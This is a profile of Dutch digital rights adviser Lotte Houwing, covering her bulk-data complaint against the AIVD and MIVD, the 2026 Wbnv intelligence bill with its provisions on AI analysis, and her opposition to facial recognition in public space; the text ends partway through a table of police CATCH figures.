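# Lotte Houwing: policy adviser at Bits of Freedom

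## Her training, her employer and her role

Lotte Houwing is a Dutch policy adviser and researcher at Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation in Amsterdam. She works on government surveillance, mainly the powers of the Dutch intelligence and security services and facial recognition in public space. Her most concrete result came in June 2022, when a complaint she had filed for Bits of Freedom led to an order for the services to destroy data about millions of people.

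Both subjects have drawn her into the debate on artificial intelligence. Facial recognition is an AI technique. A bill of August 2026 to replace the current Dutch intelligence law would allow the intelligence services to analyse bulk data with AI, according to *Nu ter consultatie*, Bits of Freedom's notes to a podcast episode on which Houwing discussed the bill. Bulk data are large collections of data, mostly about people the services are not investigating. Much of Houwing's work concerns who may gather the data in the first place and who can make them delete it, whereas arguments about AI and surveillance often focus on what the software can do.

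### Education and first years

*Stop the Creep of Biometric Surveillance Technology* (Houwing, 2020), an opinion piece for the *European Data Protection Law Review*, lists her degree as a research master in "Functionality of the Law" from the University of Groningen, completed with distinction. A research master is a Dutch degree for students who want to go on to academic research. Her profile at about:intel, an online forum on intelligence and surveillance policy, also mentions a background in philosophy and links the master's to the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 (Wiv 2017), in wording that suggests she wrote her thesis on the act. Neither source gives a thesis title or makes clear where she studied philosophy or whether she took a degree in it.

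The act dates from 2017 and she had graduated by the middle of 2020, so she studied it while it was new and the country was still arguing over it. She has spent much of her career since then working on the same act.

The philosophy also shows in her writing. In the 2020 article she makes the legal argument that face surveillance in public space is at odds with European data protection law, but she also argues that turning faces into data makes people into "walking barcodes". Her about:intel profile mentions a special interest in power between government institutions and people, and she tends to frame legal questions in those terms.

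Her public profiles list no job before Bits of Freedom and give no joining date. The earliest known article under her name dates from December 2019. She had joined the organisation by June 2020, when she was signing as its researcher and policy adviser.

### Bits of Freedom

Houwing's employer, Bits of Freedom, is a foundation that dates from 1999. Its board acts as employer and oversees the finances, and an advisory board of outside experts meets twice a year. Bits of Freedom's *About us* lists a permanent staff of fourteen, including Houwing and three other policy advisers. This is a small team for an organisation that covers subjects from online platforms to police cameras, which helps to explain why Houwing's name comes up so often on the subject of the secret services.

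Bits of Freedom gets its money from thousands of donors, dozens of corporate supporters, funds and project subsidies. Hundreds of volunteers also contribute to its work each year. It takes no money from governments or Big Tech, which matters for Houwing because her job includes bringing complaints against government services. According to its 25th-anniversary timeline, Bits of Freedom suspended most of its activities in 2006 for financial reasons. It started again in 2009 under a new director, Ot van Daalen, with money from the internet provider XS4ALL.

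Bits of Freedom says it wants the power of technology to lie with people who work for a strong democracy under the rule of law. The organisation's *What we do* lists five methods: research, building movements, public campaigns, lobbying and legal action. For 2025 to 2027 the organisation has divided its work into four overlapping programmes, on young people and technology, security, civic space, and bodily integrity. Facial recognition falls under bodily integrity, because the organisation believes people should control the data about their own bodies. One aim of the security programme is for the government to stop surveilling innocent citizens.

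Bits of Freedom's general position on state surveillance is more moderate than its campaigns might suggest. It wants surveillance to be targeted and predictable, with strong oversight and safeguards. This leaves room for intelligence services to watch particular people for particular reasons.

Bits of Freedom also helped to found European Digital Rights (EDRi), the European association of digital rights organisations. In *The importance and future of our European work* (2023), Bits of Freedom writes that it took the initiative in 2003 with nine other organisations, when the collaboration spanned seven countries. Bits of Freedom's anniversary timeline lists the initiative under 2001. The later year is the better founding date, since EDRi celebrated its twentieth birthday in 2023. By then it had 47 member organisations in 22 countries and a team of around 18 people in Brussels. EDRi gives Houwing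 a way to reach readers who don't know Dutch and a way into European lawmaking, which sets some of the rules on facial recognition.

### The Dutch services and their overseers

The Netherlands has two intelligence and security services, the AIVD (general) and the MIVD (military). The Wiv 2017 sets out their tasks, their powers and the oversight of both. EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet* (2026), a question-and-answer piece by a Dutch current affairs programme, explains that the act allows them, for example, to listen in on conversations or hack computers to investigate threats to national security. Opponents nicknamed the act the *sleepwet*, or dragnet act, because it let the services collect data indiscriminately. Bits of Freedom campaigned against it, and in a 2018 referendum more people voted against the law than for it. It took effect anyway, and the services were still working under it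 in the autumn of 2026.

Two bodies oversee the intelligence services, at different stages. The TIB (*Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden*) must approve certain intrusive powers before the services use them. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the TIB had rejected a plan to hack an unnamed company and download information about millions of its clients, because it judged that the service had not justified the plan properly and that hacking the data of so many people was disproportionate. Between May 2018 and April 2019, the TIB checked 2,159 requests and rejected 4.5% of them. This low rate may mean that the services prepare their requests carefully, or that the TIB is lenient.

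The CTIVD (*Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*) is the review committee for both services. It has two departments. The oversight department investigates on its own initiative but cannot force the services to do anything, even if it finds a practice unlawful. The complaints department can issue binding decisions, but only after someone has complained. Houwing objected in *Hooray Bits of Freedom freed the data of millions of people*, an article on EDRi's website, that this arrangement leaves Dutch society dependent on organisations like hers for effective supervision.

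The August 2026 bill would replace the Wiv 2017 with a law on the protection of national security, the Wbnv. Both campaigners and the two oversight bodies have criticised it. In September 2026 the oversight bodies jointly judged the bill out of balance because it extends the services' powers while reducing the safeguards (CTIVD, 2026).

### What she does

Houwing's title has varied a little. In 2020 she was a "researcher and policy advisor" working on state surveillance. Her about:intel profile gives the same title and adds that she leads the government surveillance programme at Bits of Freedom. The profile is undated but mentions that her complaint succeeded, so it dates from June 2022 or later. Her speaker profile in InfoconDB, a conference database, calls her only "policy advisor" and lists her main subjects as the secret services and biometric surveillance, which means identifying, following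 or analysing people by bodily features such as the face. Bits of Freedom still listed her as policy adviser (*beleidsadviseur* in Dutch) in September 2026.

The change is probably just a shorter label, not a move from research into policy. EDRi already called her simply "Policy Advisor" when it published her article on the outcome of the complaint, and her about:intel profile, which also postdates that outcome, uses the longer title. Whether she still leads a programme is less clear. None of the organisation's four programmes for 2025 to 2027 is named after government surveillance, although it still keeps a standing file on state surveillance. She may have kept the responsibility under another heading. Her work on the Wbnv shows that she was still covering intelligence law in the autumn of 2026.

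The work takes several forms, the most formal of which is the legal complaint. The leading example is the complaint about bulk datasets held by the AIVD and the MIVD, on which CTIVD (2022) published its decision on 15 June 2022.

Most of her public output is articles. She writes signed pieces for Bits of Freedom in Dutch and English, on subjects including the secret services. In one, written during the coronavirus pandemic, she warned that a society that tests must not become one of "borders and control". She has also written a series of commentaries on Dutch intelligence law for international readers. One of them, *Obfuscation as a strategy to pass mass surveillance powers* (about:intel, 2023), is about a government plan under which permission to target the victims of hackers would be automatic.

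She also speaks at conferences, which is why she has an InfoconDB profile, and on her employer's podcast. In the episode of 18 September 2026 she said that the new intelligence law had been given its name rather late, and that the choice was politically very clever because nobody is likely to vote against protecting national security. The remark is typical of her plainer style, while her article on the bill, published the day before, goes into the legal detail.

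Bits of Freedom also advises regulators, which attracts less notice. In *With a single click, users can see every photo of the person*, an interview with the Dutch philanthropic Adessium Foundation, Houwing described how Bits of Freedom found in 2024 that an AI company was offering the Dutch market its database of faces, built from photographs scraped from the internet. Bits of Freedom took its findings to the Dutch Data Protection Authority. Other European regulators had already fined the company, but it has no base in Europe and had avoided the penalties, so Bits of Freedom also suggested other ways to hold it to account. The authority looked into these options, including whether it could hold the company's Dutch customers responsible. This is Houwing's own account, and she did not say whether the authority acted against any customer.

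### Her words and the organisation's

An adviser in a small organisation often writes texts that appear without her name, and her colleagues may write on the same subjects. It is therefore safest to attribute to Houwing only what she has signed or is quoted as saying, and to attribute unsigned texts from Bits of Freedom to the organisation, even when they cover her subjects.

News coverage of the Wbnv shows why the rule is needed. In *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* (2026), published by Nieuws.nl, the Dutch news agency ANP quoted Bits of Freedom as warning of infringements of citizens' fundamental rights and freedoms. Houwing had published on the bill a few weeks earlier and may well have contributed to that warning, but ANP credited it to the organisation, so it counts as the organisation's. The podcast notes of September 2026 contain statements from both. The remark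 about the law's name is a quotation from Houwing, but the claim that the oversight body faces a 30% cut in staff is in the unsigned text around it, so it is a claim by Bits of Freedom.

Houwing's work is sometimes hard to separate from her employer's. According to her about:intel profile, Houwing filed the complaint about bulk datasets, whereas the CTIVD calls it Bits of Freedom's complaint. These accounts are consistent, since she filed it as part of her job and the organisation was the complainant, but she should not get sole credit for the result. Her signed articles often use "we", as the 2020 opinion does throughout. There she was plainly speaking for her employer as well as for herself, but she still put her name to the argument. In the Adessium interview, she says that "we" discovered that the company was selling its database in the Netherlands, but that she herself found her own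 photographs in it after a request for access to the data.

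## The complaint that made the intelligence services delete data

The complaint arose from an investigation by the CTIVD's oversight department into how the AIVD and the MIVD gathered bulk datasets by hacking, and what they did with the data afterwards. The CTIVD's *Over het verzamelen van bulkdatasets met de hackbevoegdheid* (2020, report 70) covers the first eighteen months of the Wiv 2017, from May 2018 to November 2019. The department concluded that the services were keeping some of these datasets unlawfully and advised them to destroy the data at once.

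### The relevance assessment

When the services hack a computer, they must choose a particular target, but the act does not limit what they may copy from it. The main protection for everyone else is article 27, which requires the services to assess as soon as possible whether data from special powers such as hacking are relevant to an investigation. They must destroy irrelevant data immediately. They have a year to finish the assessment, which they can extend by six months, and must then destroy anything they have not assessed.

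Relevant data fall under a looser rule. The services may keep them for as long as they remain significant for the purpose at hand, with no fixed deadline. This is reasonable for a suspect's phone number, but the services had declared entire datasets relevant, sometimes after removing a part, such as data from countries that played no role in current investigations. The eighteen-month limit then no longer protected anyone in the dataset. Under the services' own policy, the declaration even covered data they did not yet have, which a running operation would add later.

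The CTIVD called this a *kunstgreep*, a trick to extend the retention period. The act does not allow the services to declare a whole bulk dataset relevant, because a large amount of the data in it plainly isn't.

The CTIVD accepted that the duty to assess data "as soon as possible" was hardly workable for bulk data. Analysts search the same dataset repeatedly as they learn more, data that are irrelevant to one team may later matter to another, and bulk data stay useful for much longer than eighteen months. In December 2019 the CTIVD had therefore called the practice unlawful without asking the services to destroy the data, hoping that they and the ministers would find a solution. They had not found one by August 2020.

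### The ministers refuse

The ministers of the interior and defence sent report 70 to parliament on 22 September 2020. In their covering letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2020), they accepted most of the CTIVD's recommendations but not the destruction of the datasets. They argued that relevance was an "open norm", new in the Wiv 2017, and that the services had applied it lawfully. They also considered it irresponsible to destroy data of such operational importance.

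They gave examples of what hacked bulk data had made possible. The services had located Dutch people who had travelled to ISIS territory and learned more about suspected Iranian involvement in killings in the Netherlands. The data had also helped them investigate homemade bombs used against Dutch soldiers and identify people involved in nerve gas attacks in Syria. The ministers offered further explanation only to the parliamentary committee that deals with the services. The examples concern hacked bulk data in general, so they don't show which of the disputed datasets the services still needed.

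The ministers introduced a temporary regulation instead of destroying the data. It took effect on 3 November 2020 and set rules for accessing bulk datasets and sharing them with partner services. It also required the services to reassess periodically whether to keep each dataset. More intrusive data was subject to stricter access rules and more frequent reassessment.

### The complaint and the ruling

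Houwing submitted the complaint on behalf of Bits of Freedom in a letter dated 7 July 2021. Bits of Freedom objected that the ministers had ignored the advice in report 70. It asked for the datasets to be destroyed and also raised the sharing of the data with foreign services.

Normally a person complains to the CTIVD about their own treatment. In EDRi's *Bits of Freedom files a complaint against intelligence services* (2022), Houwing explained that mass retention called for a broader complaint, so Bits of Freedom complained on behalf of everyone whose data the services held. It was the first organisation to bring such a collective complaint. An individual would have struggled to complain, since people have little chance of finding out that they are in a secret dataset.

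The complaint succeeded despite the ministers' refusal because it went to the CTIVD's complaints department. The ministers had been free to decline the oversight department's advice, but the complaints department's judgments are binding under article 124 of the Wiv 2017. The complaints department also applies a wider test. According to a CTIVD press release (2022), it considers whether the services behaved properly as well as lawfully, so it could examine how carefully they had applied the temporary regulation.

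On 15 June 2022 the department upheld the complaint and ordered the services to destroy the bulk datasets, according to the CTIVD's *Beslissing klacht Bits of Freedom* (2022). On the relevance assessment, it agreed with the oversight department that the services had kept the data beyond the legal limit of a year and a half. The reassessment periods in the temporary regulation could not replace the time limit in the act. The services had also been careless with the reassessments, as their reasons for keeping the data came too late or were not explained well enough. Addie Stehouwer, who chairs the complaints department, said in DutchNews.nl's *Security services ordered to destroy bulk data gleaned in hacks* (2022) that the data included "information which they know will never be relevant".

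Report 70 and the complaint concerned nine datasets, but the order covered only five. In a letter of the same day, the ministers explained that the services had already destroyed the other four because they no longer had a reason to keep them (Tweede Kamer, *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD*, 2022). Less than two years earlier, the ministers had called destruction irresponsible. That judgment evidently did not hold for those four, though the remaining five may still have been valuable.

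The part of the complaint about foreign services did not lead to an order. The department found that the AIVD and the MIVD had not shared data from the five datasets abroad, but it looked only at the period since report 70, so whether they had shared any of the data earlier remained open. The ministers told the Tweede Kamer that there had been no sharing with international partners, without mentioning this limit.

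The ministers promised to carry out the order immediately. They defended the use of bulk data, pointing out that the CTIVD itself did not dispute the need for it and stressing that the five datasets served investigations into threats from abroad. They accepted that the temporary regulation could not replace the statutory time limit, which Bits of Freedom had succeeded in getting enforced. But they argued that the ruling confirmed that the Wiv 2017 was unsuited to bulk datasets, used it to make the case for changing the time limit, and announced new legislation.

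### Houwing's reading of the case

In her article of 17 June 2022, Houwing concluded instead that the services were collecting more data than they could handle and not respecting the rules, including rules the government had written to give them more leeway. The government had defended keeping the data by saying they were "not necessarily irrelevant". Houwing objected that this could justify storing anything, since any information might become relevant one day.

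She also described what the complaints department found in a months-long investigation, which included an inspection of the services' systems. The MIVD had started to examine whether the data were still relevant only after Bits of Freedom complained. The services had not restricted access to a limited number of employees, as the regulation required. When the department asked what they needed the data for, the services could say little more than how often they had searched them. The version of her article on about:intel adds that if the number of searches were enough to prove relevance, the services could justify keeping a dataset by searching it.

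Her account of the late and inadequate reasons matches the ministers' own letter. Her argument about the law is less complete, because she did not discuss the CTIVD's view that the time limit was a poor fit for bulk data. The services still had to obey the act as it stood, but the CTIVD's view helps to explain why the ministers could lose the case and still have an argument for new legislation. The figure of "millions" of people comes from Bits of Freedom. The CTIVD's press release and the ministers' letter give the number of datasets, not people.

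Houwing's criticism of the oversight system is stronger. The complaints department had held its binding power for four years without using it. It could do so now because an outside organisation had read a public report and acted on it. The about:intel version notes that civil society organisations often don't know about unlawful practices because intelligence work is secret. If the CTIVD had not published report 70, Bits of Freedom would have had little basis for a complaint.

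### What the services destroyed

The ministers had two weeks to say how and when they would destroy the data. According to Bits of Freedom's *Good news* (2022), the services made the datasets unavailable on the day of the ruling and were to destroy them within three months. EDRi credited its version of the article, *Good news* (Austin, 2022), to Evelyn Austin, then director of Bits of Freedom.

The case ended with the CTIVD's letter to Houwing of 3 November 2022, *De klacht van Bits of Freedom*. Well before the deadline, the services had destroyed the great majority of the data in the five datasets, keeping only the data about people and organisations under investigation. They did not have to undo anything they had already done with the data, so intelligence drawn from it could remain.

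The ministers told the complaints department what percentage of the data remained, but the letter to Houwing does not include the figure. The method for separating the data is a state secret. The department, which had discussed the method with the services beforehand, judged the process careful and closed the case. Bits of Freedom therefore could not check the result and had to rely on the department's word that the right data were gone, though that is better than relying on the services alone.

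### Report 84: new faults in 2026

Four years later the CTIVD again found the services breaking the rules on bulk data. It published its findings in July 2026 as report 84, *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD*. By then a temporary act had changed the time limit at the centre of the complaint. The services could still use bulk datasets obtained through special powers for eighteen months, but could then ask the minister for another year, under binding supervision by the CTIVD. They had to review periodically whether to remove datasets obtained through general powers, such as those from informants.

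The CTIVD considered these safeguards adequate but found problems in how the services applied them. The services' use of bulk data had grown considerably and spread to more parts of both organisations without central control. They sometimes failed to recognise a collection as a bulk dataset, which meant the safeguards might not be applied to it at all. They also lacked a clear view of when the review periods for individual datasets ended, and had not carried out some of the reviews.

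In several cases, employees could also access data in restricted datasets without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended, which was unlawful. The services' logs were not good enough to establish properly afterwards who had used which data.

The CTIVD also objected to the purposes for which some departments used bulk data. These departments kept certain large datasets outside the normal safeguards because they used them only to "support" the services' work, but the CTIVD found no legal basis for this exception. Bits of Freedom's *The intelligence services want more power* gives training computer models as an example of unlawful use for purposes other than intelligence. Bits of Freedom suspected that the services were using these models to develop AI that could collect and analyse even more data.

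The ministers replied on 1 July 2026, in a letter that appears in the Eerste Kamer's *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (2026). They accepted most of the thirteen recommendations in whole or in part. They wrote that the services had since completed the overdue reviews and were working on software that would link access to the duration of an employee's permission. Better logging would take longer and depend on what was technically feasible.

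The ministers conceded that the supporting uses had no legal basis. They said the datasets were mostly technical, contained very little personal data, and were not given to intelligence teams in bulk. They did not promise to stop these uses. Instead, they wanted to discuss with the CTIVD what to do until there was a new law, which might provide a legal basis.

The ministers rejected one recommendation outright. The CTIVD had asked for a way to decide when to assess several datasets together, because the services can combine search results from different sets and learn more about a person than they could from any one set. The ministers replied that the regulation required a separate assessment of each dataset, and that a joint assessment would probably put even fairly harmless sets under heavy restrictions. This practical objection does not address the CTIVD's concern about what the services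 can learn by combining sets.

Bits of Freedom responded with two unsigned articles. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes* recalled the earlier complaint and concluded that the services had apparently learned nothing. The comparison is fair about the repeated breaches, but the retention problem had changed. In 2020 the services had deliberately declared whole datasets relevant and the ministers had defended them, whereas in 2026 the services had missed reviews and the ministers admitted it.

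Bits of Freedom also accused the services of buying data from hackers and so helping to fund the insecurity of everyone's data. The ministers' letter partly supports this accusation. The ministers argued that leaked data, or data for sale, could count as "publicly accessible", which can allow looser access rules. But they said the services would no longer use that label when it was unclear whether the data were, or had ever been, open to the public. Bits of Freedom saw all this as a reason to strengthen binding oversight in the coming revision of the Wiv 2017, and called on everyone in the Netherlands to respond to the public consultation.

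## Her criticism of Dutch intelligence law, 2019 to 2026

In 2026, Bits of Freedom called for stronger binding oversight, as Houwing had in December 2019 in her earliest article for about:intel. In each of two later bills, the government proposed to give the overseers more power to stop operations already under way, but also to reduce the checks beforehand, which Houwing considers more important.

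### Sharing data with foreign services

The 2019 article was about raw data, which the services have not yet processed, filtered or analysed. The AIVD or the MIVD needed the minister's permission to give raw data to a foreign service. It also had to inform the CTIVD and forbid the recipient to pass the data on. In *Casual attitude in intelligence sharing is troubling*, EDRi's version of the article under her name, Houwing discussed a CTIVD report that had found ten cases of unlawful sharing. The services had also failed to inform the CTIVD eight times in eight months. Some of their agreements with other countries dated from the 1960s, and there were others that neither the CTIVD nor the services could find.

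She mainly argued that the minister's permission protects nobody if the minister doesn't know the risks. The services write notes on how far they can trust each foreign partner, but some requests for permission left out a note that would have marked the partner as a risk. She wanted the TIB to review the minister's approval before any data left the country, and the CTIVD to be able to stop violations at once.

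The ministers' temporary regulation of November 2020 set rules for sharing bulk datasets. The CTIVD later gained some binding powers, but policy moved towards less advance review by the TIB.

Houwing wrote about oversight again in an article on about:intel on 20 July 2021, two weeks after filing the complaint about bulk datasets. The government was preparing a second proposal to amend the Wiv 2017, which, according to the article's summary, could "fundamentally threaten effective oversight". The title raises the question of whether the proposal was one step forward and two steps back. By April 2022 the government was also consulting on a separate, temporary act, while the broader reform of the Wiv 2017 continued.

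### The temporary act on offensive cyber programmes

The temporary act applied to investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. Bits of Freedom responded to the draft in a letter dated 12 April 2022, with Houwing's name in the letterhead. A year later Houwing (2023) spoke to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, and in June she contributed an article to about:intel's *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act*, a discussion among several experts.

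Houwing's sharpest objection was that the proposal would give suspected hackers more protection than their victims. A hostile hacker may work through a computer that someone else owns and still uses. Under the Wiv 2017, the services had to pass a stricter proportionality test before hacking the equipment of people who were not targets. Under the proposal, once they had permission to hack one of a target's devices, they could extend it to everything else the target used, including computers the target had broken into. An outside body would weigh the intrusion only if the services later asked to prolong the permission.

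She also objected to a new power to intercept cable traffic to find out which data streams were worth a regular request. The services would not have to make this interception as targeted as possible. They could store the results for six months. They could not use them for intelligence, but they could share them with foreign services for technical analysis. Outsiders could not judge the scale of the interception. According to Houwing, the TIB had tried to include information about it in its annual report, but the minister stopped publication by invoking the criminal penalties for revealing state secrets.

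The government presented the act as a shift from review in advance to supervision during and after an operation, which would suit the fast pace of cyber defence. The CTIVD would get binding powers, and the minister could appeal against its decisions. Houwing welcomed the binding powers but asked why they had to mean less prior review, which can prevent harm before it happens. She gave the example of technical risks, which the services had to describe when they asked to hack a system because other people and companies might depend on it. The bill dropped that duty. She thought the services could save time by streamlining their internal procedures or using the urgent procedure more often. This reasonably answers the argument about speed, but she didn't estimate how much time it would save.

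The act still passed. The Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, debated it in the 2023–2024 session, and on 16 May 2024 about:intel described it as a new law that gave the services expanded powers. The act supplemented the Wiv 2017. Bert Hubert, a former AIVD employee who later worked at the TIB, wrote in *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law* that it "vastly expands" when the services can intercept traffic at Dutch internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other.

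In April 2023 Houwing complained that parliament was discussing powers to collect data without knowing what rules would apply to the data afterwards. Those rules came in an amendment. In the draft on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation website, a service could ask to keep a bulk dataset longer once a year had passed since acquiring it. By 2026 that period was eighteen months. The CTIVD's binding supervision of extensions met part of what she had demanded in 2019.

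### The government's case for the Wbnv

The government presented the Wbnv on 28 August 2026. In the official announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid* (2026), defence minister Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius argued that countries such as Russia, China and Iran were exploiting unrest in the world. The government's central argument is again about speed. The services must have each hack reviewed beforehand, and the government believes there is often no time for this when an opponent is moving quickly. It also wants the services to work more closely with banks, universities and online platforms, which often hold relevant information.

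The bill has 274 articles, compared with 172 in the current act, and a 347-page explanatory memorandum, according to Peter Koop's response to the consultation, *Opvolger van de Wiv 2017* (2026). Koop is an independent analyst who writes a research blog on signals intelligence and works part-time at Radboud University. He considered it almost impossible to comment on everything in the time available.

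Houwing titled her September article on the bill *De nieuwe inlichtingenwet gaat verder dan ver* ("The new intelligence law goes further than far"). The podcast notes link to it and list Bits of Freedom's main objections. Like Houwing, Koop criticized the bill's new name. He found the memorandum's one-sentence justification unsatisfying because the bill does not differ fundamentally from its predecessors, which had kept the old name since 1987.

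### Hacking first and asking later

Bits of Freedom objects that the bill splits hacking into three steps and requires permission only when the services take data. In *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet*, Hubert (2026) traced the steps to article 76, which covers breaking into a device, article 77, which covers installing software on it, and article 78, which covers using the data for intelligence. He read the bill as requiring serious permission only for the third step.

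This matters most for "positioning", the memorandum's term for operations in which the services could break into digital infrastructure now because it might be useful later. Hubert quoted the memorandum's statement that such operations may also be aimed at "non-targets", and concluded that the services would need no outside approval for them. He warned that somebody else might find any hidden entrance the services build. The bill also drops the explicit duty to consider technical risks, which Houwing had defended in 2023. According to Hubert, the government's reason is that the services will weigh those risks anyway.

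The government cites the Russian secret service, Chinese hackers and terrorist groups such as IS as examples of why speed is needed. These examples support acting quickly against known opponents, but they are a weaker justification for entering the systems of people who are not under investigation, when there is no immediate threat and so more time to ask for approval.

### A year of powers against designated opponents

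For "evident opponents", the services could use their powers for a year without asking permission each time. The podcast notes describe this as a year without prior approval, which is correct for each use of a power but leaves out a check at the start. aivdwatch (2026) explained in *Een apart opponentenregime, hard nodig of niet aan beginnen?* that the new overseer would first review whether an organisation qualifies, and would have binding supervision over which people the services link to it.

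The regime would cover organisations that belong to hostile states or probably act on their orders, as well as terrorist groups on certain EU sanctions lists. Few people would dispute that the services should investigate Russian military intelligence, but it is harder to decide who counts as connected to it. Hubert told EenVandaag that people with only a limited relationship to a country such as Iran could more easily end up under investigation, and called the regime a "dangerous shortcut". The binding supervision is meant to prevent this, but the services would not need approval under it before using their powers against a particular person.

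Hubert also pointed out that the reviewers already approve 98% of requests to hack or eavesdrop, which he thinks shows that the services have enough freedom to operate. But the approval rate doesn't measure how long approval takes, and the government complains mainly about delay.

### Developing technology and using AI

At present the services may use their powers only for their core task of protecting national security and the democratic order. According to Bits of Freedom, the bill would also let them use those powers to develop technology for their own work. The ministers had conceded after report 84 that such uses of bulk data lacked a legal basis, and the bill could supply one. Koop welcomed the bill's rules on internal research and development, and thought the Wiv 2017 should already have included such rules. But Bits of Freedom opposes letting the services gather people's data for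 this research, and rules on research do not have to allow that.

The services could also analyse bulk data with AI. The podcast notes claim that they could use existing and future technology almost without restrictions, and Hubert wrote that the bill removes the rules on AI. Both claims go too far, because Koop identified several restrictions:

- Under article 36, the services may not start an investigation into a person without human involvement.
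- Article 33 requires the minister's permission before the services introduce a "risk application". This is a system that works unpredictably and also serves a sensitive purpose, namely examining biometric features remotely or identifying previously unknown people and organisations.
- According to the memorandum, the services may not pass automated results to, for example, the police or prosecutors without significant human input.

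The restrictions have gaps. Once an investigation has begun, automation can continue without human involvement. A system that works predictably does not count as a risk application, however sensitive its purpose. After the minister has approved a risk application, lower-ranking staff can approve its actual use. Koop also found it unclear whether a human must be involved before the services give automated results to foreign partners, the kind of sharing that Houwing criticised in 2019.

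Nieuws.nl reported that Bits of Freedom, in its response to the consultation, shared the fear of another campaign group, Privacy First, that the law would allow experiments with AI. The best argument for broad wording came from Rowin Jansen, who teaches national security law at Radboud University. He told EenVandaag that a law tied to today's technology soon goes out of date, but acknowledged that open rules are dangerous in the hands of an autocrat.

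### A smaller overseer and an emergency switch

The TIB and the CTIVD would merge into a new body, the *College van Toetsing en Toezicht* (CTT). The government says the CTT will be able to stop unlawful investigations and that, if the services disagree, a court will decide. This resembles the binding power that Houwing has sought since 2019. Hubert objected that article 188 stops the CTT from halting a sufficiently important operation, though he presented his piece as a first analysis and invited corrections.

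Hubert also gave the 30% figure that Bits of Freedom uses for the cut in the overseer's staff, but he applied it to the members and told EenVandaag that two of the six would go, so the figure probably refers to the decision-makers, not the whole staff. Both also object that the CTT would have to judge each request without using what it knows from earlier ones, so a reviewer who had seen a service break its promises could not take this into account. Jansen expected the merger to improve cooperation if the new body has enough staff, expertise and money.

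In an emergency, the government could suspend the rules on oversight altogether. The podcast notes do not specify what would count as an emergency or how long a suspension could last, and the strength of the objection depends on both. The existing overseers are also concerned about the broad emergency powers, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026).

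### Where the critics agree

The two overseers' joint response supports much of Bits of Freedom's case. According to the CTIVD, the overseers questioned whether the provisions on opponents, bulk data and AI were necessary and proportionate, and found too few guarantees that the CTT would be independent and properly equipped. They also raised a problem the podcast notes don't mention, which is that ministers could delegate more decisions to the services, making it harder for parliament to hold anyone to account.

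The overseers were more favourable to the bill in some respects. They accepted that the threats had become more serious, praised the plan to give internal compliance and audit a legal basis, and proposed improvements. Hubert saw no point in repairing the bill article by article. Koop thought the bill mostly rearranged, clarified and supplemented the existing rules, although the title of his response also refers to more room for the services and less for oversight. Jansen thought a broader law was necessary and found none of the individual steps dramatic, but he agreed with the overseers that the combined effect matters more than any single change.

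The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much extra power the services need. Critics who accept the need for a new law still want oversight to grow with the powers. Heerma, the interior minister, says the bill already contains new safeguards against arbitrary and unlawful use of them.

In late October 2026 the Wbnv was still a draft. The public had commented on it, but parliament had not yet decided which powers and safeguards would become law.

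## Facial recognition, European partners and the EU AI Act

Houwing's other main subject is facial recognition in public space, where the police and private companies matter more than the intelligence services. She set out her position in her 2020 opinion piece for the *European Data Protection Law Review*.

### The 2020 opinion

Houwing opposed all biometric surveillance in public space, for four reasons. One was that people cannot opt out, because they have to enter public space to take part in society and cannot change their faces. Some countries also forbid people to cover their faces. She also argued that the surveillance affects everyone, however narrow its purpose. To keep people on a watchlist out of a building, the operator has to scan every visitor.

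She considered facial recognition discriminatory by design. It makes more mistakes with women, transgender and non-binary people and people of colour, and she was unsure whether developers could fix this. Even an accurate system would sort people in societies that already treat them unequally, and probably make the inequality worse. She also objected that the technology reduces people to data. Some vendors even claim to read emotions or personality from a face, which she compared to physiognomy, the discredited idea that facial features reveal character.

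The main proposals at the time were a moratorium, new regulation and a ban, and Houwing saw problems with each. Supporters of a moratorium wanted to pause the technology until developers had dealt with its errors and bias. She thought they might well succeed, but that the technology might become "more dangerous, the better it works". A pause would also give companies time to lobby and find customers, while the public got used to the idea and campaigners grew tired.

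She worried about new regulation because of function creep, the spread of a power or dataset beyond its original purpose. A government that allows face surveillance only against terrorism can later classify more groups as terrorist, and other agencies will want access to the data.

Houwing preferred that regulators enforce existing law. She thought the mass processing of biometric data already conflicted with European data protection principles, and that enforcing those principles would strengthen the law as a whole. But she accepted that an explicit ban might be necessary, because enforcement might also be the law's weakest point and several countries were already using facial recognition in public.

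The law was less clear for the police. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive permits them to process biometric data if this is strictly necessary, there are suitable safeguards, and EU or national law allows it. Houwing doubted that any law on mass face surveillance could meet this standard, but saw that the question could lead to long disputes, which was another reason for an explicit ban.

### The case for police use

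Houwing's claim that better technology is more dangerous was about mass surveillance, and she exempted uses such as unlocking a phone. The Dutch government maintains that its police don't carry out biometric surveillance. The police use a system called CATCH, which compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of suspects and convicted criminals.

In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kathmann, Lahlah en Mutluer* (2024), a set of answers to parliamentary questions, justice minister Van Weel wrote that the police do not use real-time facial recognition. They search for a suspect's face only after an offence, in a database of people convicted of, or arrested for, offences punishable by at least four years in prison.

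Experts also check the results, according to the Dutch police's annual figures, *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*. One expert decides whether a photo is good enough to use. CATCH then lists the most similar faces, and an expert compares them with the photo. If there is a possible match, two other experts examine it independently. The police treat the outcome only as a lead. Dutch courts have refused to accept a match as sufficient evidence on its own, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026), an Oxford overview of AI in criminal justice.

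The police figures for 2022 and 2023, and the Blavatnik School's for 2024, show a growing number of matches in Dutch investigations:

| Year | Photos submitted | Suitable photos | Matches | Matches as a share of suitable photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 | 21% |
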